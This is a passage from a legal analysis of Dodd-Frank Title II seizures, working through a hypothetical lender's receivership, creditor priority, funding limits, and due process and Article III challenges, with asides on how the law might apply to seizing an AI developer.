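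| Friday, 6 p.m. | Not started | Calder's board votes to oppose; a group of investors offers Calder a $12 billion loan |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | 0 | The court receives the sealed petition, and Calder's lawyers get copies |
| Friday, 8:30 p.m. | 1½ | The chief judge schedules a closed hearing |
| Saturday, 7 a.m. | 12 | Calder files its sealed opposition |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | 15 | The hearing begins |
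| Saturday, 5 p.m. | 22 | The judge refuses the petition and gives written reasons |
| Saturday, 10 p.m. | 0 | The Secretary files an amended petition, and a new 24 hours begins |
| Sunday, 9 a.m. | 11 | The judge holds another closed hearing |
| Sunday, 3 p.m. | 17 | The judge approves the petition, and the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver |

At the Saturday hearing, Calder argues that it is not a financial company. Lending brings in 80 percent of its revenue, and processing loan payments for other lenders brings in another 9 percent. Calder calls the processing an ordinary software business, which would leave its financial revenue below the 85 percent threshold. The FDIC's regulation lists financial data processing as a financial activity, so the Treasury includes the processing, for a total of 89 percent. The judge finds the Treasury's classification reasonable.

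Calder also submits a report in which an economist argues that Calder's failure would hurt only its own creditors. The judge cannot consider the report, because the effect on financial stability is not one of the two reviewable findings.

The investors' offer is more useful to Calder. With $4 billion in cash and a $12 billion loan, Calder could pay the $15 billion due on Wednesday. The offer is relevant to the Secretary's finding that no private alternative could prevent the default, but the judge may not review that finding. Calder's lawyers therefore present the offer only as evidence that the company can pay its debts.

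The petition does not mention the offer, which arrived only an hour before the filing. The judge decides that the Treasury ignored an important fact and denies the petition. If the judge had not ruled by 7 p.m., the petition would have succeeded despite the omission.

On Saturday evening Treasury officials call the investors without revealing the court case. The investors say they need ten days to inspect Calder's loans and might then withdraw. The Secretary adds this to the findings and refiles. On Sunday Calder's lawyers argue that the investors would move faster if they knew how urgent it was, but Calder's directors could not safely tell them. The judge may suspect that the lawyers are right, but the Secretary's decision now passes the arbitrary and capricious test because the Secretary has considered the offer and given a supported reason for discounting it.

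Calder remained in control of its business for almost two days after learning of the Secretary's decision, and section 5382 did not freeze its assets during that time. A lender would struggle to move billions of dollars in loans over a weekend, but an AI developer's most valuable asset may be a trained model, a set of computer files that its staff could copy or send abroad much faster. Giving such a company the notice it needs for a hearing could therefore defeat the purpose of the seizure.

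## What the receiver can do, and when control ends

Calder's directors lose control of the company as soon as the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver on Sunday afternoon. Under section 5390 of the U.S. Code, the receiver takes over the rights and powers of the company and its shareholders, directors and officers. It can therefore do alone what would normally take a board resolution or a shareholder vote. The old board can still appeal, but shareholders and creditors keep little more than a right to whatever payment the statute gives them.

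### Powers over the business

The FDIC can run the company, collect the money owed to it and sell its assets. It can transfer any asset or debt without the consent of any court, customer or creditor. It can also merge the company with another, although antitrust officials normally get 15 days to examine the deal.

The FDIC may also appoint itself receiver of most US subsidiaries other than insured banks, insurers and brokers. The FDIC and the Secretary must agree that the subsidiary is in default or in danger of default, and that taking it over would both reduce serious harm to financial stability or the economy and help to liquidate the parent. Section 5390 requires neither a court petition for this step nor a finding that the subsidiary is a financial company. After a ruling against a lender, the FDIC could therefore also take over the lender's failing software subsidiary, which Title II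 would not cover if it were a separate company.

The receiver can cancel any contract or lease it considers burdensome if it decides that canceling would help wind up the company in an orderly way. The other party can claim its direct losses but not lost profits. If Calder had rented an office for ten years and the FDIC canceled the lease after two, the landlord could collect the rent due up to the cancellation but nothing for the remaining eight years.

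Title II gives derivatives and repurchase agreements special treatment because Lehman's counterparties could cancel theirs and collect their money when Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Under Title II, a failed firm's counterparties must wait one business day before they can cancel because of the failure. If the FDIC moves their contracts to a solvent company within that time, they can no longer cancel for that reason.

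If the FDIC asks, courts must pause any lawsuit involving the company for up to 90 days, and section 5390 bars almost all court orders that would restrain the receiver. Few steps need a judge's approval. One is borrowing by a bridge company (described below) against property already pledged to another lender, if the new lender would rank equal to or ahead of the existing one.

The FDIC can also reverse some transactions from before the seizure, including transfers made within the previous two years to cheat creditors, and some payments that favored one creditor over others in the last 90 days, or in the last year if the creditor was an insider. It can ask a court to freeze a person's assets without showing that the harm would be immediate and irreparable. These powers would help if Calder had sold loans cheaply to a friend during its two days of warning. They would help much less if someone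 had copied an AI model, because the receiver could recover one copy without knowing whether others existed.

### Why the company must be liquidated

Title II does not allow the FDIC to rehabilitate a company and return it to its shareholders. Under Section 5384 of the U.S. Code, the law's purpose is to liquidate failing companies in a way that limits both the danger to the financial system and moral hazard. Shareholders who expected to get their company back would have less reason to avoid risks that could ruin it.

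The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, section 5386, turns this purpose into rules for the receiver. The FDIC must determine that its action is necessary for financial stability and not meant to preserve the company. It must make unsecured creditors bear losses in their order of priority, and it may pay shareholders only after paying every other claim and repaying the government's loans in full.

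The FDIC must remove the managers and directors responsible for the company's "failed condition". That test would need rewriting for a company that had not failed. The FDIC may also recover up to two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible, or pay from any period if there was fraud.

The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes replacing the whole board and the chief executive. The FDIC would choose their successors using a roster of people it has already vetted. It would try to keep most other employees because they know how to run the business.

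### How the business can stay open

While liquidating a company, the FDIC can keep parts of its business running by moving them into a bridge company, a temporary company that the FDIC charters. The FDIC chooses the bridge company's directors and decides which assets and debts to move into it, but the debts may not exceed the assets. The bridge company pays no tax on its income and is not legally a government agency.

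The FDIC plans to use a bridge company in a strategy called "single point of entry", which it developed in 2013 for the largest banking groups. In such a group, a parent company typically owns the bank, the securities broker and other businesses that deal with customers. The FDIC would seize only the parent and move nearly all of its assets, including its shares in those businesses, to the bridge company. The parent's shareholders and most of its unsecured creditors would be left with claims against the receivership.

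Suppose the parent has $100 billion in assets and $98 billion in debts, $30 billion of it in long-term bonds. If the FDIC leaves the bonds in the receivership, the bridge company starts with the same assets and only $68 billion in debts. It can then strengthen a subsidiary that has lost money, for example by forgiving a loan the parent made to it. Depositors and other customers would keep dealing with the same subsidiaries on Monday morning.

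As with a failed bank, the FDIC would ideally take over on a Friday and use the weekend to set up the bridge company. The new managers would then sell or close some businesses and restructure the rest. An independent adviser would value what remained, and the old parent's creditors would receive shares and bonds in a successor company. The FDIC expects the process to take at least nine months.

The result closely resembles a Chapter 11 reorganization, with the creditors as the new owners. The old parent is liquidated and its shareholders probably lose everything, but much of the business survives. The statute expressly permits bridge companies, so the FDIC can fairly call this liquidation, but it might surprise voters who heard in 2010 that large failed firms would be closed.

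The plan also depends on preparations that Title II does not require. Since 2017, a Federal Reserve rule has required the parent companies of globally important US banking groups to keep a minimum amount of long-term debt that can absorb losses, and has restricted the parents' short-term borrowing. Regulators classed eight US groups as globally important in 2024. A lender like Calder, which the rule does not cover, might have much less debt that the FDIC could safely leave behind in the receivership. The FDIC says that if a group's resources could not cover its subsidiaries' losses, some subsidiaries might need separate insolvency proceedings.

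When Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, released the plan, he acknowledged that people would doubt it until the agency had carried it out successfully (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The consultancy FedFin (2024) objected that the FDIC had left important choices open, including how it would handle claims, and that this undermined the certainty Gruenberg had promised. The objection has some merit, because the FDIC says the plan does not bind it, but a rigid plan might not suit the next crisis.

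### Who gets paid

Creditors file their claims with the FDIC instead of a court. They get at least 90 days to file, and the FDIC then has 180 days to decide each claim. If the FDIC does not decide in time, the claim counts as rejected, and the creditor has 60 days to sue in federal court. Delay favors the government here, as it does at the seizure stage, where the seizure is approved automatically if the judge does not rule within 24 hours.

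Lenders with collateral can rely on it up to its value. The FDIC pays everyone else in this order:

1. the receiver's own expenses
2. money owed to the United States, including loans made for the receivership
3. employees' recent wages, up to $11,725 each, adjusted for inflation
4. recent contributions owed to employee benefit plans, also capped
5. general creditors, such as suppliers and most bondholders
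6. subordinated creditors, who agreed to rank behind general creditors
7. pay owed to senior executives and directors
8. shareholders

Creditors of the same rank normally receive the same share of what they are owed. But the FDIC can pay some of them more if it determines that this is necessary for purposes such as keeping essential operations running or getting more for the assets. No creditor may receive more than the face value of its claim. The FDIC's own rules bar extra payments to shareholders, subordinated creditors and holders of unsecured debt with a term of more than one year.

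Every creditor must also get at least as much as an ordinary Chapter 7 liquidation, without the FDIC, would have paid it.

Suppose Calder owes its $94 billion to the five groups of creditors in the table below. The FDIC raises $80 billion from the business after repaying its government loans, and the process costs $1 billion. A hurried Chapter 7 sale would have raised $70 billion and cost the same. For simplicity, assume Calder owes no back wages or taxes.

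| Billions of dollars | Owed | FDIC treats general creditors equally | FDIC pays suppliers and short-term lenders in full | Chapter 7 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Short-term lenders | 18 | 14 | 18 | 10.4 |
| Bondholders | 30 | 23.4 | 19 | 17.4 |
| Subordinated creditors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shareholders | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

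After the FDIC pays the secured lenders and the costs, $39 billion is left for $50 billion of general claims. Equal treatment would give each general creditor 78 cents on the dollar. If the FDIC instead pays the suppliers and short-term lenders in full, the bondholders get 63 cents on the dollar. That is $4.4 billion less in total than under equal treatment, but still above the 58-cent minimum.

Paying the suppliers in full is easy to defend, because the bridge company may need their services and the cost to bondholders is small. Paying the short-term lenders in full is harder to justify, because the statute does not allow unequal payments for the purpose of calming markets, even if they might stop a run on similar companies. The FDIC would have to show a benefit to the receivership itself, for instance that the lenders would otherwise cut off credit that preserved the business's value.

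The minimum also protects creditors less than it seems to, because it is based on an estimate of what a hypothetical sale would have raised. A forced sale in a panic might raise very little, so the minimum would be low just when creditors most needed protection.

### Where the money comes from

A bridge company may need cash before it can sell anything. Once the Treasury Secretary has accepted a liquidation plan, the FDIC can borrow that cash from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which works as a line of credit. The interest rate must be higher than the average rate on comparable corporate debt, which gives the FDIC a reason to switch to private lenders as soon as it can.

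For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total assets, as shown in its latest financial statements. After that, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, and the FDIC and the Treasury must first agree on a repayment schedule.

Calder owes $15 billion on Wednesday. To repay it on time, the FDIC would need $11 billion on top of Calder's cash, but the initial limit, 10 percent of Calder's assets, is only $10 billion. The FDIC could switch to the higher limit early by working out the fair value of the assets within days. If that value were $80 billion, all of it available for repayment, the limit would be $72 billion. Or the FDIC could leave the short-term loans in the receivership, where nobody would have to repay them on Wednesday.

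The government ranks near the top of the list of claims, so the sale of the company should normally repay the Fund. If it does not, the FDIC must recover the shortfall within five years. It first charges creditors who received extra payments, except for payments that kept essential operations going. For example, if the short-term lenders in the table had received their full $18 billion early and the assets then proved worth too little to repay the Fund, the FDIC could take back everything above the lenders' normal share. It would then charge any remaining shortfall to large financial companies, mainly those with at least $50 billion in assets, at higher rates for larger and riskier ones.

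On this basis the FDIC says that taxpayers will bear no losses. The law requires this, but the arrangement assumes that other large financial companies can afford to pay. In a general crisis many of them might be struggling too. If charging them on time would seriously harm the financial system, the FDIC can extend the five-year period with the Secretary's approval, and the Treasury could then wait a long time for its money.

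### When the receivership ends

The FDIC's appointment as receiver ends after three years, under section 5382 of the U.S. Code. The FDIC's chairperson can extend it for one year by certifying to the two banking committees in Congress that more time is needed both to improve the return on the assets or reduce losses on them and to protect financial stability. A second one-year extension requires the same certification, the Secretary's agreement and a report to the committees with a specific plan for finishing the receivership.

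After five years, the receivership can be extended only to finish lawsuits involving the receiver. The council of regulators that designates important nonbank companies must find that the FDIC did its best to finish on schedule and that the litigation justifies the delay. The receivership must then end within 90 days after the litigation ends.

A bridge company has its own limit of two years, which the FDIC can extend by one year up to three times. It loses its temporary status sooner if it merges with an ordinary company or if private buyers acquire at least 80 percent of its shares. If neither happens before the time runs out, the FDIC must begin dissolving it. The FDIC doesn't need a judge's approval to extend either the receivership or the bridge company.

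## Due process: notice and a fair chance to be heard

Calder's shareholders would learn of the petition only after the FDIC had taken control of their company. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and critics of Title II argue that a seizure like Calder's breaks this rule. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A company's creditors, shareholders and officers have property that the Fifth Amendment protects.
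2. The government must give people notice and a meaningful hearing before it takes their property, or promptly afterward in an emergency.
3. Title II gives most of these people neither.
4. Title II therefore violates the Due Process Clause.

Thomas and Margaret Merrill make this case at greatest length. Stanford law professor Kenneth Scott makes it more bluntly in *Dodd-Frank* (2012). He thinks that if Title II is constitutional, the Due Process Clause gives financial companies very little protection. But according to Law360 (2012), two other law professors, Douglas Baird and Edward Morrison, reviewed the constitutional objections in *Dodd-Frank for Bankruptcy Lawyers* (2011) and found them unpersuasive.

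### What each group could lose

The claim about property is the easiest to defend. Shares are property, and Merrill cites a 1988 Supreme Court decision that treated even an unsecured creditor's claim as property. A job counts as property if the employee has an unexpired contract, but not if the company can fire the employee at any time.

How much the shareholders lose in a seizure depends on whether Calder is failing, which is also what the two sides would dispute in court. If Calder's assets are worth less than its debts, its shares were already nearly worthless, and the receiver takes little from the shareholders. If Calder really has $6 billion more in assets than in debts, they could lose all $6 billion.

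The table sets out what Title II gives each group.

| Group | What it could lose | Notice beforehand | Say in the seizure | Rights afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its business and its existence | Yes | A sealed hearing on two findings | An appeal on the same two findings, unless its board consented |
| Shareholders | Usually everything they invested | No | None | Payment only if money is left after every other claim |
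| Creditors | Part of what the company owes them | No | None | A claim to the FDIC, then a lawsuit over that claim |
| Directors | Their seats and up to two years' pay | Yes, as board members | Only in the company's name | Only an appeal in the company's name |
| Other senior officers | Their jobs and up to two years' pay | Not guaranteed | None | No way to contest the seizure itself |

### Seizing first and holding the hearing later

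The government must normally hold a hearing before it takes property. But the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for more than a century, and the government would rely on them to defend Title II.

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the meat had gone bad. A city ordinance let them seize and destroy spoiled food without going to court. The warehouse company refused to hand over the poultry, so the city shut down its whole business. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency because the poultry would keep for three months in storage, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

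The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies the same due process rule to states and cities. The Court largely let lawmakers decide whether bad food was urgent enough to justify acting without a hearing. It also considered that the city would have to pay for someone to guard the poultry in the meantime, and that the guard might fail. Officials who feared that an AI developer's staff would copy a model during a hearing could make the same argument.

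But the ruling depended on the owner's right to sue afterward. The people who had destroyed the food would lose unless they convinced a jury that it was unfit to eat, and the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner. The Court also called the shutdown of the rest of the warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had chosen not to press that point. The remark did not decide the case, but it could help an AI developer if the government seized the whole company because one of its models was dangerous.

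The leading case on banks is *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). In May 1946 federal regulators put a conservator in charge of California's Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. They accused its managers of falsifying records and using the association for personal gain, and a director of unlawfully removing a $50,000 cashier's check while examiners were in the building. The regulators agreed to hold a hearing afterward and supplied a list of charges. The association's shareholders went to court instead, and a three-judge panel blocked the hearing and removed the conservator without a trial.

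The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Robert Jackson called it "drastic" to seize a bank before holding a hearing, but accepted the practice because a bank could not keep its credit while regulators investigated it. Title II rests on very similar reasoning.

*Fahey* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Most of the opinion addresses whether Congress had given regulators too much power to write their own rules, and only one paragraph addresses the timing of the hearing. Scott reasonably reads the decision as depending on a prompt hearing after the seizure, but that hearing was before the agency that had made the charges, and the Court left open whether any judge could review the result. The government could therefore argue that *Fahey* does not require a court hearing after a seizure, but it would still have to explain why Title II doesn't provide an agency hearing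 afterward either.

Jackson also ruled against the shareholders because the association had accepted a federal charter that allowed regulators to take it over, and its shareholders could not keep the benefits of the charter while attacking its conditions. Merrill notes that later cases extended this reasoning to deposit insurance, where a bank accepts the risk of sudden seizure in return for a government guarantee. He argues that other financial companies never made such a bargain. This is convincing for a lender like Calder, but less so for a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve supervises and whose main subsidiary takes insured deposits. An AI developer with no federal charter or guarantee could use Merrill's argument with more force than most of the companies that Title II covers.

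*Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) concerned the suspension of a bank president rather than the seizure of a company. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted the president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for lying to the FDIC and to his own bank. The FDIC suspended him the next month without first holding a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The FDIC scheduled the hearing for 19 days after his request, but he sued before it took place.

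The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. The banker had a constitutional interest in keeping his job, but the FDIC needed to act quickly to protect depositors and public confidence. The indictment also gave some assurance that the suspension was justified, because a grand jury had already found probable cause. Title II has no equivalent to the grand jury's finding. The votes of the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards offer some assurance, but they come from the agencies seeking the seizure.

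The history of the statute in *Mallen* hurts the case for Title II more than the ruling does. The law Congress passed in 1966 gave a suspended banker no hearing before or after the suspension. A federal court held this unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress added a post-suspension hearing in 1978. Title II puts shareholders in the position bankers were in before that change. The Court in *Mallen* also recognized that a suspended banker has an interest in a decision made without "excessive haste", which counts against Title II because it gives the judge only 24 hours.

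The Court returned to the timing of later hearings in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). Halima Culley and Lena Sutton had each lent a car to someone who was then arrested for a drug offense. Alabama seized the cars and, 10 and 13 days later, filed forfeiture cases to keep them permanently. The women wanted an earlier hearing on whether the police could hold the cars in the meantime. The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate preliminary one.

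*Culley* would help the government if Title II offered a full hearing some weeks after a seizure, because shareholders could not also demand an earlier one. But the Court assumed that the owner would eventually get a hearing on the forfeiture itself. A slow hearing also does less harm when the property is a car, which will normally still be there when the judge rules. The FDIC could sell much of a lender in the same few months.

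### The defense of Title II

Chicago's inspectors and Long Beach's regulators offered no hearing before they acted. Title II gives the company notice and a hearing before a judge with life tenure, who can refuse the petition. Judged only by the steps before a seizure, Title II protects the company more than the procedure in *Fahey* did.

The government can also argue that shareholders were heard through the board of directors, which represents the company in all its other disputes. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors also have no say beforehand, because the board files without asking them first and the automatic stay binds them at once. Under Title II, they keep their claims and are entitled to at least what they would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation.

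Baird and Morrison support this part of the defense. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2011), they describe Title II as a narrow exception to bankruptcy law that keeps bankruptcy's basic principles and effectively permits reorganization. If they are right, creditors lose less by being kept out of bankruptcy court than the word "liquidation" suggests. According to Law360, they also concluded that Congress has the power to limit judicial review in this way and that such limits have precedents.

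That is a good answer to creditors who fear the FDIC will cheat them, but a weaker one to people who say the FDIC should never have taken over the company. In bankruptcy, creditors can ask the judge to dismiss the case once they hear about it, whereas Title II gives them no way to undo the receivership. Law360 also warns against relying too much on academic opinion, since many scholars at first saw no serious constitutional case against the Affordable Care Act, but the challenge reached the Supreme Court.

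Surprise seizures may also be rare. Merrill cites a 1996 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington observed that bank regulators usually raise their concerns over a long period, which gives a bank an informal chance to respond. The managers of a large bank holding company would probably have had similar warnings. But Title II doesn't require any warning, and the managers of a company that the Federal Reserve doesn't supervise might have had none. According to a law review article that Merrill cites, regulators closed 21 banks without prior notice in 2009. A private warning to managers also doesn't help shareholders and creditors.

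The government's best argument is that public notice could cause the disaster the law is meant to prevent. If the Treasury wrote to every Calder creditor on Friday, the lenders who still could would withdraw their money before the hearing. *Cold Storage* suggests that judges should largely defer to Congress's judgment of that danger.

### How much the hearing is worth

Some members of Congress think the existing review is enough. At a July 2013 hearing, which the House Committee on Financial Services published as *Examining Constitutional Deficiencies and Legal Uncertainties in the Dodd-Frank Act* (2014), Representative Al Green of Texas pointed out that Title II provides for judicial review, though he accepted that people could disagree about whether it provides enough. Critics say it provides so little that the court hearing is nearly meaningless.

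Scott illustrates this with a petition filed at the close of business. By the next morning, the company must study the government's documents and value thousands of securities itself, many of which rarely trade. The judge then has an afternoon to read everything and reach a decision. Merrill adds that the government can write its legal arguments weeks ahead, including its answer to a due process objection, while the company may have to start from nothing. The company could therefore lose its due process objection to the short deadline because it had too little time to prepare.

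How serious this is depends on why the Secretary says the company is failing. A dispute over whether Calder's loans are worth $93 billion or $97 billion could take months to resolve properly. But a judge could establish in an hour that Calder has $4 billion in cash and owes $15 billion on Wednesday. Scott assumes that most disputes will be about the value of assets, but many financial companies fail because they run out of cash, and one day might be enough for some of those cases.

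The limit on what the judge may review is harder to defend. Merrill points out that the government cannot cut off a person's welfare benefits based on findings the person never gets to dispute, yet five of the Secretary's seven findings cannot be challenged. The limit is easier to defend for some of these findings, because courts don't usually require an individual hearing on broad predictions about the economy, such as whether a failure would harm financial stability. But whether a private investor could save Calder is a question about one firm, and its managers may know more about the answer than the Treasury does.

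Merrill also worries that Title II mentions only arbitrary decisions, while the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary "or otherwise not in accordance with law". If the omission means the judge cannot ask whether the Secretary misread the statute, Merrill thinks it is very likely unconstitutional. A court could avoid the problem by treating a misreading of the law as arbitrary.

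Because the liquidation continues during an appeal, Scott doubts that winning the appeal could repair the damage. He also doubts that the company could get money instead, because the main statute for money claims against the United States does not cover violations of due process. The company could claim that the government took its property without paying for it, but the government might reply that Congress made the appeal the only remedy. Merrill thinks this claim may survive, because courts assume Congress has not blocked such claims unless the statute clearly does so. If Scott is right, Calder's owners would have less protection than the owner of 47 barrels of poultry had in 1908.

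### Weighing another day against a panic

To decide how much process the Constitution requires, courts usually apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh three things:

- how much the private person stands to lose
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the better procedure

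In a Title II case, the company's potential loss could hardly be larger. The risk of a mistake is also substantial when the dispute is over asset values. Calder's capital is 6 percent of its assets, so if officials undervalued the assets by slightly more than that, a solvent company would look insolvent. The judge would not correct the error if the officials' method was reasonable. Agreement among three agencies lowers the risk, but all three may be using the same figures.

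The government would counter with the danger of a financial crisis. Merrill admits that if judges have to choose between unfairness to one company and an economic disaster, they will probably accept the unfairness. But he argues that *Mathews* requires courts to weigh the benefits and burdens of a particular extra safeguard, not to make that broader choice. For example, a court would consider whether the benefit of giving the company a second day under seal outweighs the added risk of a panic. Merrill thinks no court could answer this question meaningfully, although he expects that asking it would improve the company's chances.

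He may be too pessimistic about judges. If a petition were filed on Friday evening, a second day would usually end on Sunday evening, before the markets opened, and would do little harm. If it were filed on Monday evening, the second day would add another full day of trading, and Calder's remaining lenders might withdraw. A judge can understand that difference without measuring it precisely, but Title II sets the same deadline in both cases.

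The same approach leads to different results for notice before a seizure and a hearing after it. Telling thousands of shareholders and creditors in advance would make secrecy impossible, so a court would almost certainly not require it. A hearing afterward would not threaten secrecy, because the seizure would already be public. Buyers might pay less for parts of the business if a judge could later order their return, but the FDIC already accepts that risk with failed banks. The Treasury was also willing to accept it in 2009, when its draft gave the company 30 days to sue. It would be hard for the government to argue now that a later hearing is unworkable.

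A court might not apply *Mathews*. In *Culley*, the Supreme Court declined to use it because two decisions issued after *Mathews* already dealt with hearings in forfeiture cases. Merrill expects a judge with a Title II petition to look to similar procedures too, especially bank seizures. That would probably lead to much the same result as *Mathews*, because the law has long allowed regulators to seize a bank without a prior hearing but has provided for one afterward. The 24-hour hearing could well survive under either approach, at least where the company is plainly out of cash. The weakest point in the government's case is the lack of any later hearing for people who had no part in the first one.

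### Who has the strongest claim

State attorneys general challenged Title II in 2012 as creditors, because their states' pension funds had invested in large financial companies. According to Law360, they argued that Title II violates due process because creditors play no part in the decision to seize a company. A court dismissed the suit without deciding the point. Creditors have a real grievance about notice, but it is weaker because they can file claims after the seizure and are guaranteed a minimum recovery.

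Officers have a weaker claim. The FDIC must remove them only if they were responsible for the failure, so Merrill thinks a court might tell them to wait until the FDIC has found them responsible. He ranks directors higher because he believes they all lose their seats automatically, but the statute's removal rule is the same for directors as for officers. Directors also know about the petition and can decide to oppose it. The company has the most to lose, but it gets notice, a hearing and an appeal, so it can argue only that these are inadequate.

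Shareholders have the strongest due process claim, especially if the board consented to the receivership, because then no judge examines the Secretary's findings. The shareholders get no notice or hearing, and unlike creditors, they have no guaranteed minimum payment. The government also cannot easily argue that the directors spoke for them, because Title II's protection from lawsuits gives directors a reason to consent.

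The government's remaining argument is that shareholders in a failed company lose nothing because their shares are already worthless. That may be true of most companies Title II covers, but the argument would not work against the shareholders of a solvent AI developer, whose shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the day the government took over.

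## Article III: how far Congress can limit the judge

Critics of Title II also argue that Article III forbids Congress to use federal judges to make officials' decisions look like a court's. Merrill suspects that judges would find this argument even more sympathetic than the objection that Title II could deprive people of property without due process, because it involves the judges' own authority.

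Critics can make this argument even if they accept that Congress could have left judges out. When the government enforces a federal regulatory law against a private party, lawyers often call the dispute a matter of "public right", and Congress can assign it to either officials or courts. Merrill puts a Title II petition in this category because a federal official brings it, federal law governs it and it aims to prevent a panic. According to Fordham University, the law professor Brent Horton argued in 2011 that Title II wrongly moves power from the courts to the executive branch. Merrill answers that Horton treats the appointment of a receiver like a private contract dispute, which Congress has much less freedom to take away from judges.

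The Supreme Court has since narrowed the category of public rights. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. But federal officials have appointed receivers for failed national banks since the 1860s, and that history supports Merrill's view as applied to financial companies. A solvent AI developer could reply that officials have no tradition of seizing companies like it.

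Critics deny that Congress can bring in a court and then stop it from acting as one. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote in a 1944 dissent that it "is one thing for Congress to withhold jurisdiction" and another to grant it and require judges to use it in a way the Constitution forbids. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court warned the other branches against borrowing the courts' reputation "to cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action".

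Title II limits the judge in four ways that might violate Article III. The judge may review only two of the seven findings, must defer to the Secretary on those two, must let the Secretary refile after a refusal, and loses the power to decide after 24 hours.

### Two findings out of seven

A seizure is lawful only if the Secretary has properly made all seven findings, but the judge must approve it after reviewing only two of them. Merrill expects judges to be uncomfortable issuing a judgment that depends on findings they cannot review.

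The government's best precedent is *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which Justice Rutledge dissented. During the Second World War, Congress let a federal Price Administrator cap prices. A seller who thought a cap was unlawful had to protest to the Administrator within a fixed time and could then go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. Albert Yakus did neither, and prosecutors charged him with selling beef above the cap. The law barred the trial judge from considering whether the cap was lawful. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and the system of review, including a rule that stopped courts from suspending a cap while a challenge was pending.

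*Yakus* shows that Congress can require a judge to enforce an official decision without examining it. But sellers could have challenged the price cap in the Emergency Court, where Article III judges could strike it down if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Title II assigns no court to examine the other five findings.

*Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995) favors the critics. A US drug enforcement agent had a car accident in Colombia, and the people he injured sued him. The Attorney General certified that the agent had been acting within the scope of his job, which made the United States the defendant. The suit then had to fail because the government cannot be sued for injuries that occur abroad. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a judge could review the certification. Without such review, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote, judges would become "petty functionaries" who entered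 an official's decision as their own judgment.

In *Lamagno*, the Supreme Court was interpreting an ambiguous statute, but Title II is much clearer about what the judge may review. The case is therefore better evidence of how judges will want to read Title II than of what the Constitution requires.

The government could also argue that the judge's order only authorizes the Treasury Secretary to appoint the receiver, since under section 5382 of the U.S. Code the Secretary then makes the appointment. Merrill treats the court as the body that appoints, but on a narrower reading the judge is responsible only for two findings and the Secretary is responsible for the rest. Similarly, in extradition a judge decides whether there is enough evidence against a person, and the Secretary of State decides whether to hand that person over. On this reading, limiting the judge to two findings probably satisfies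 Article III, although it might still violate due process.

### Deference to the Secretary

The deferential standard is the easiest of the four limits to defend because federal judges routinely apply it to agency decisions, including decisions to seize banks. In *United Western Bank et al v. Office of Thrift Supervision et al*, Judge Amy Berman Jackson (2013) reviewed one such seizure in the same Washington court that would hear a Title II petition.

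United Western, a Colorado savings bank, lost more than $69 million in 2009. It hoped to raise about $200 million from investors, but its regulator did not believe the money would arrive and appointed the FDIC as receiver in January 2011. The bank argued that the seizure had been unnecessary. Judge Jackson replied that she could decide only whether the regulator had acted unreasonably, and she ruled for the government. Both sides had agreed that the arbitrary and capricious test applied, and she noted that most earlier decisions supported that test. Merrill's view that courts decide such cases afresh therefore looks wrong, and Title II's standard is less unusual than his comparison with bank law suggests.

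The bank still got a much fuller review than Title II allows. It could challenge all three of the regulator's stated grounds. After the bank complained about the record the government had supplied, Jackson ordered the government to produce the complete record. She ruled more than two years after the seizure. Deferential review can be thorough, but a court needs time to find out what an agency ignored.

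### Refiling after a refusal

The concern about refiling goes back to *Hayburn's Case* (1792). Congress had asked federal judges to decide which wounded Revolutionary War veterans deserved pensions, but let the Secretary of War reject their conclusions. Several judges, including five of the six Supreme Court justices, objected that this was not judicial work. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court ruled. The episode came to stand for the rule that executive officials may not overrule a court's judgment.

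Merrill thinks Title II has a similar fault in reverse, because the executive decides first and the court turns that decision into a judgment without time to think it through. The comparison is imperfect because the Secretary of War could ignore the judges, whereas a Treasury Secretary who loses must persuade the judge on a second try or win on appeal.

The government can also try again in other settings. Police who fail to get a warrant can return to a judge with more evidence, and in *Collins v. Loisel* (1923) the Supreme Court allowed a new extradition case against a man whom a court had already released. An agency that loses in court because it explained a decision badly can often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

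Refiling would be harder to defend if the Secretary resubmitted the same petition. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Article III gives judges the power to decide cases, subject to review only by higher courts. A judge's refusal would not decide the case if the Secretary could disregard it. But Title II lets the Secretary "amend and refile", so a judge could reasonably insist on new evidence or reasoning.

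### Approval by the clock

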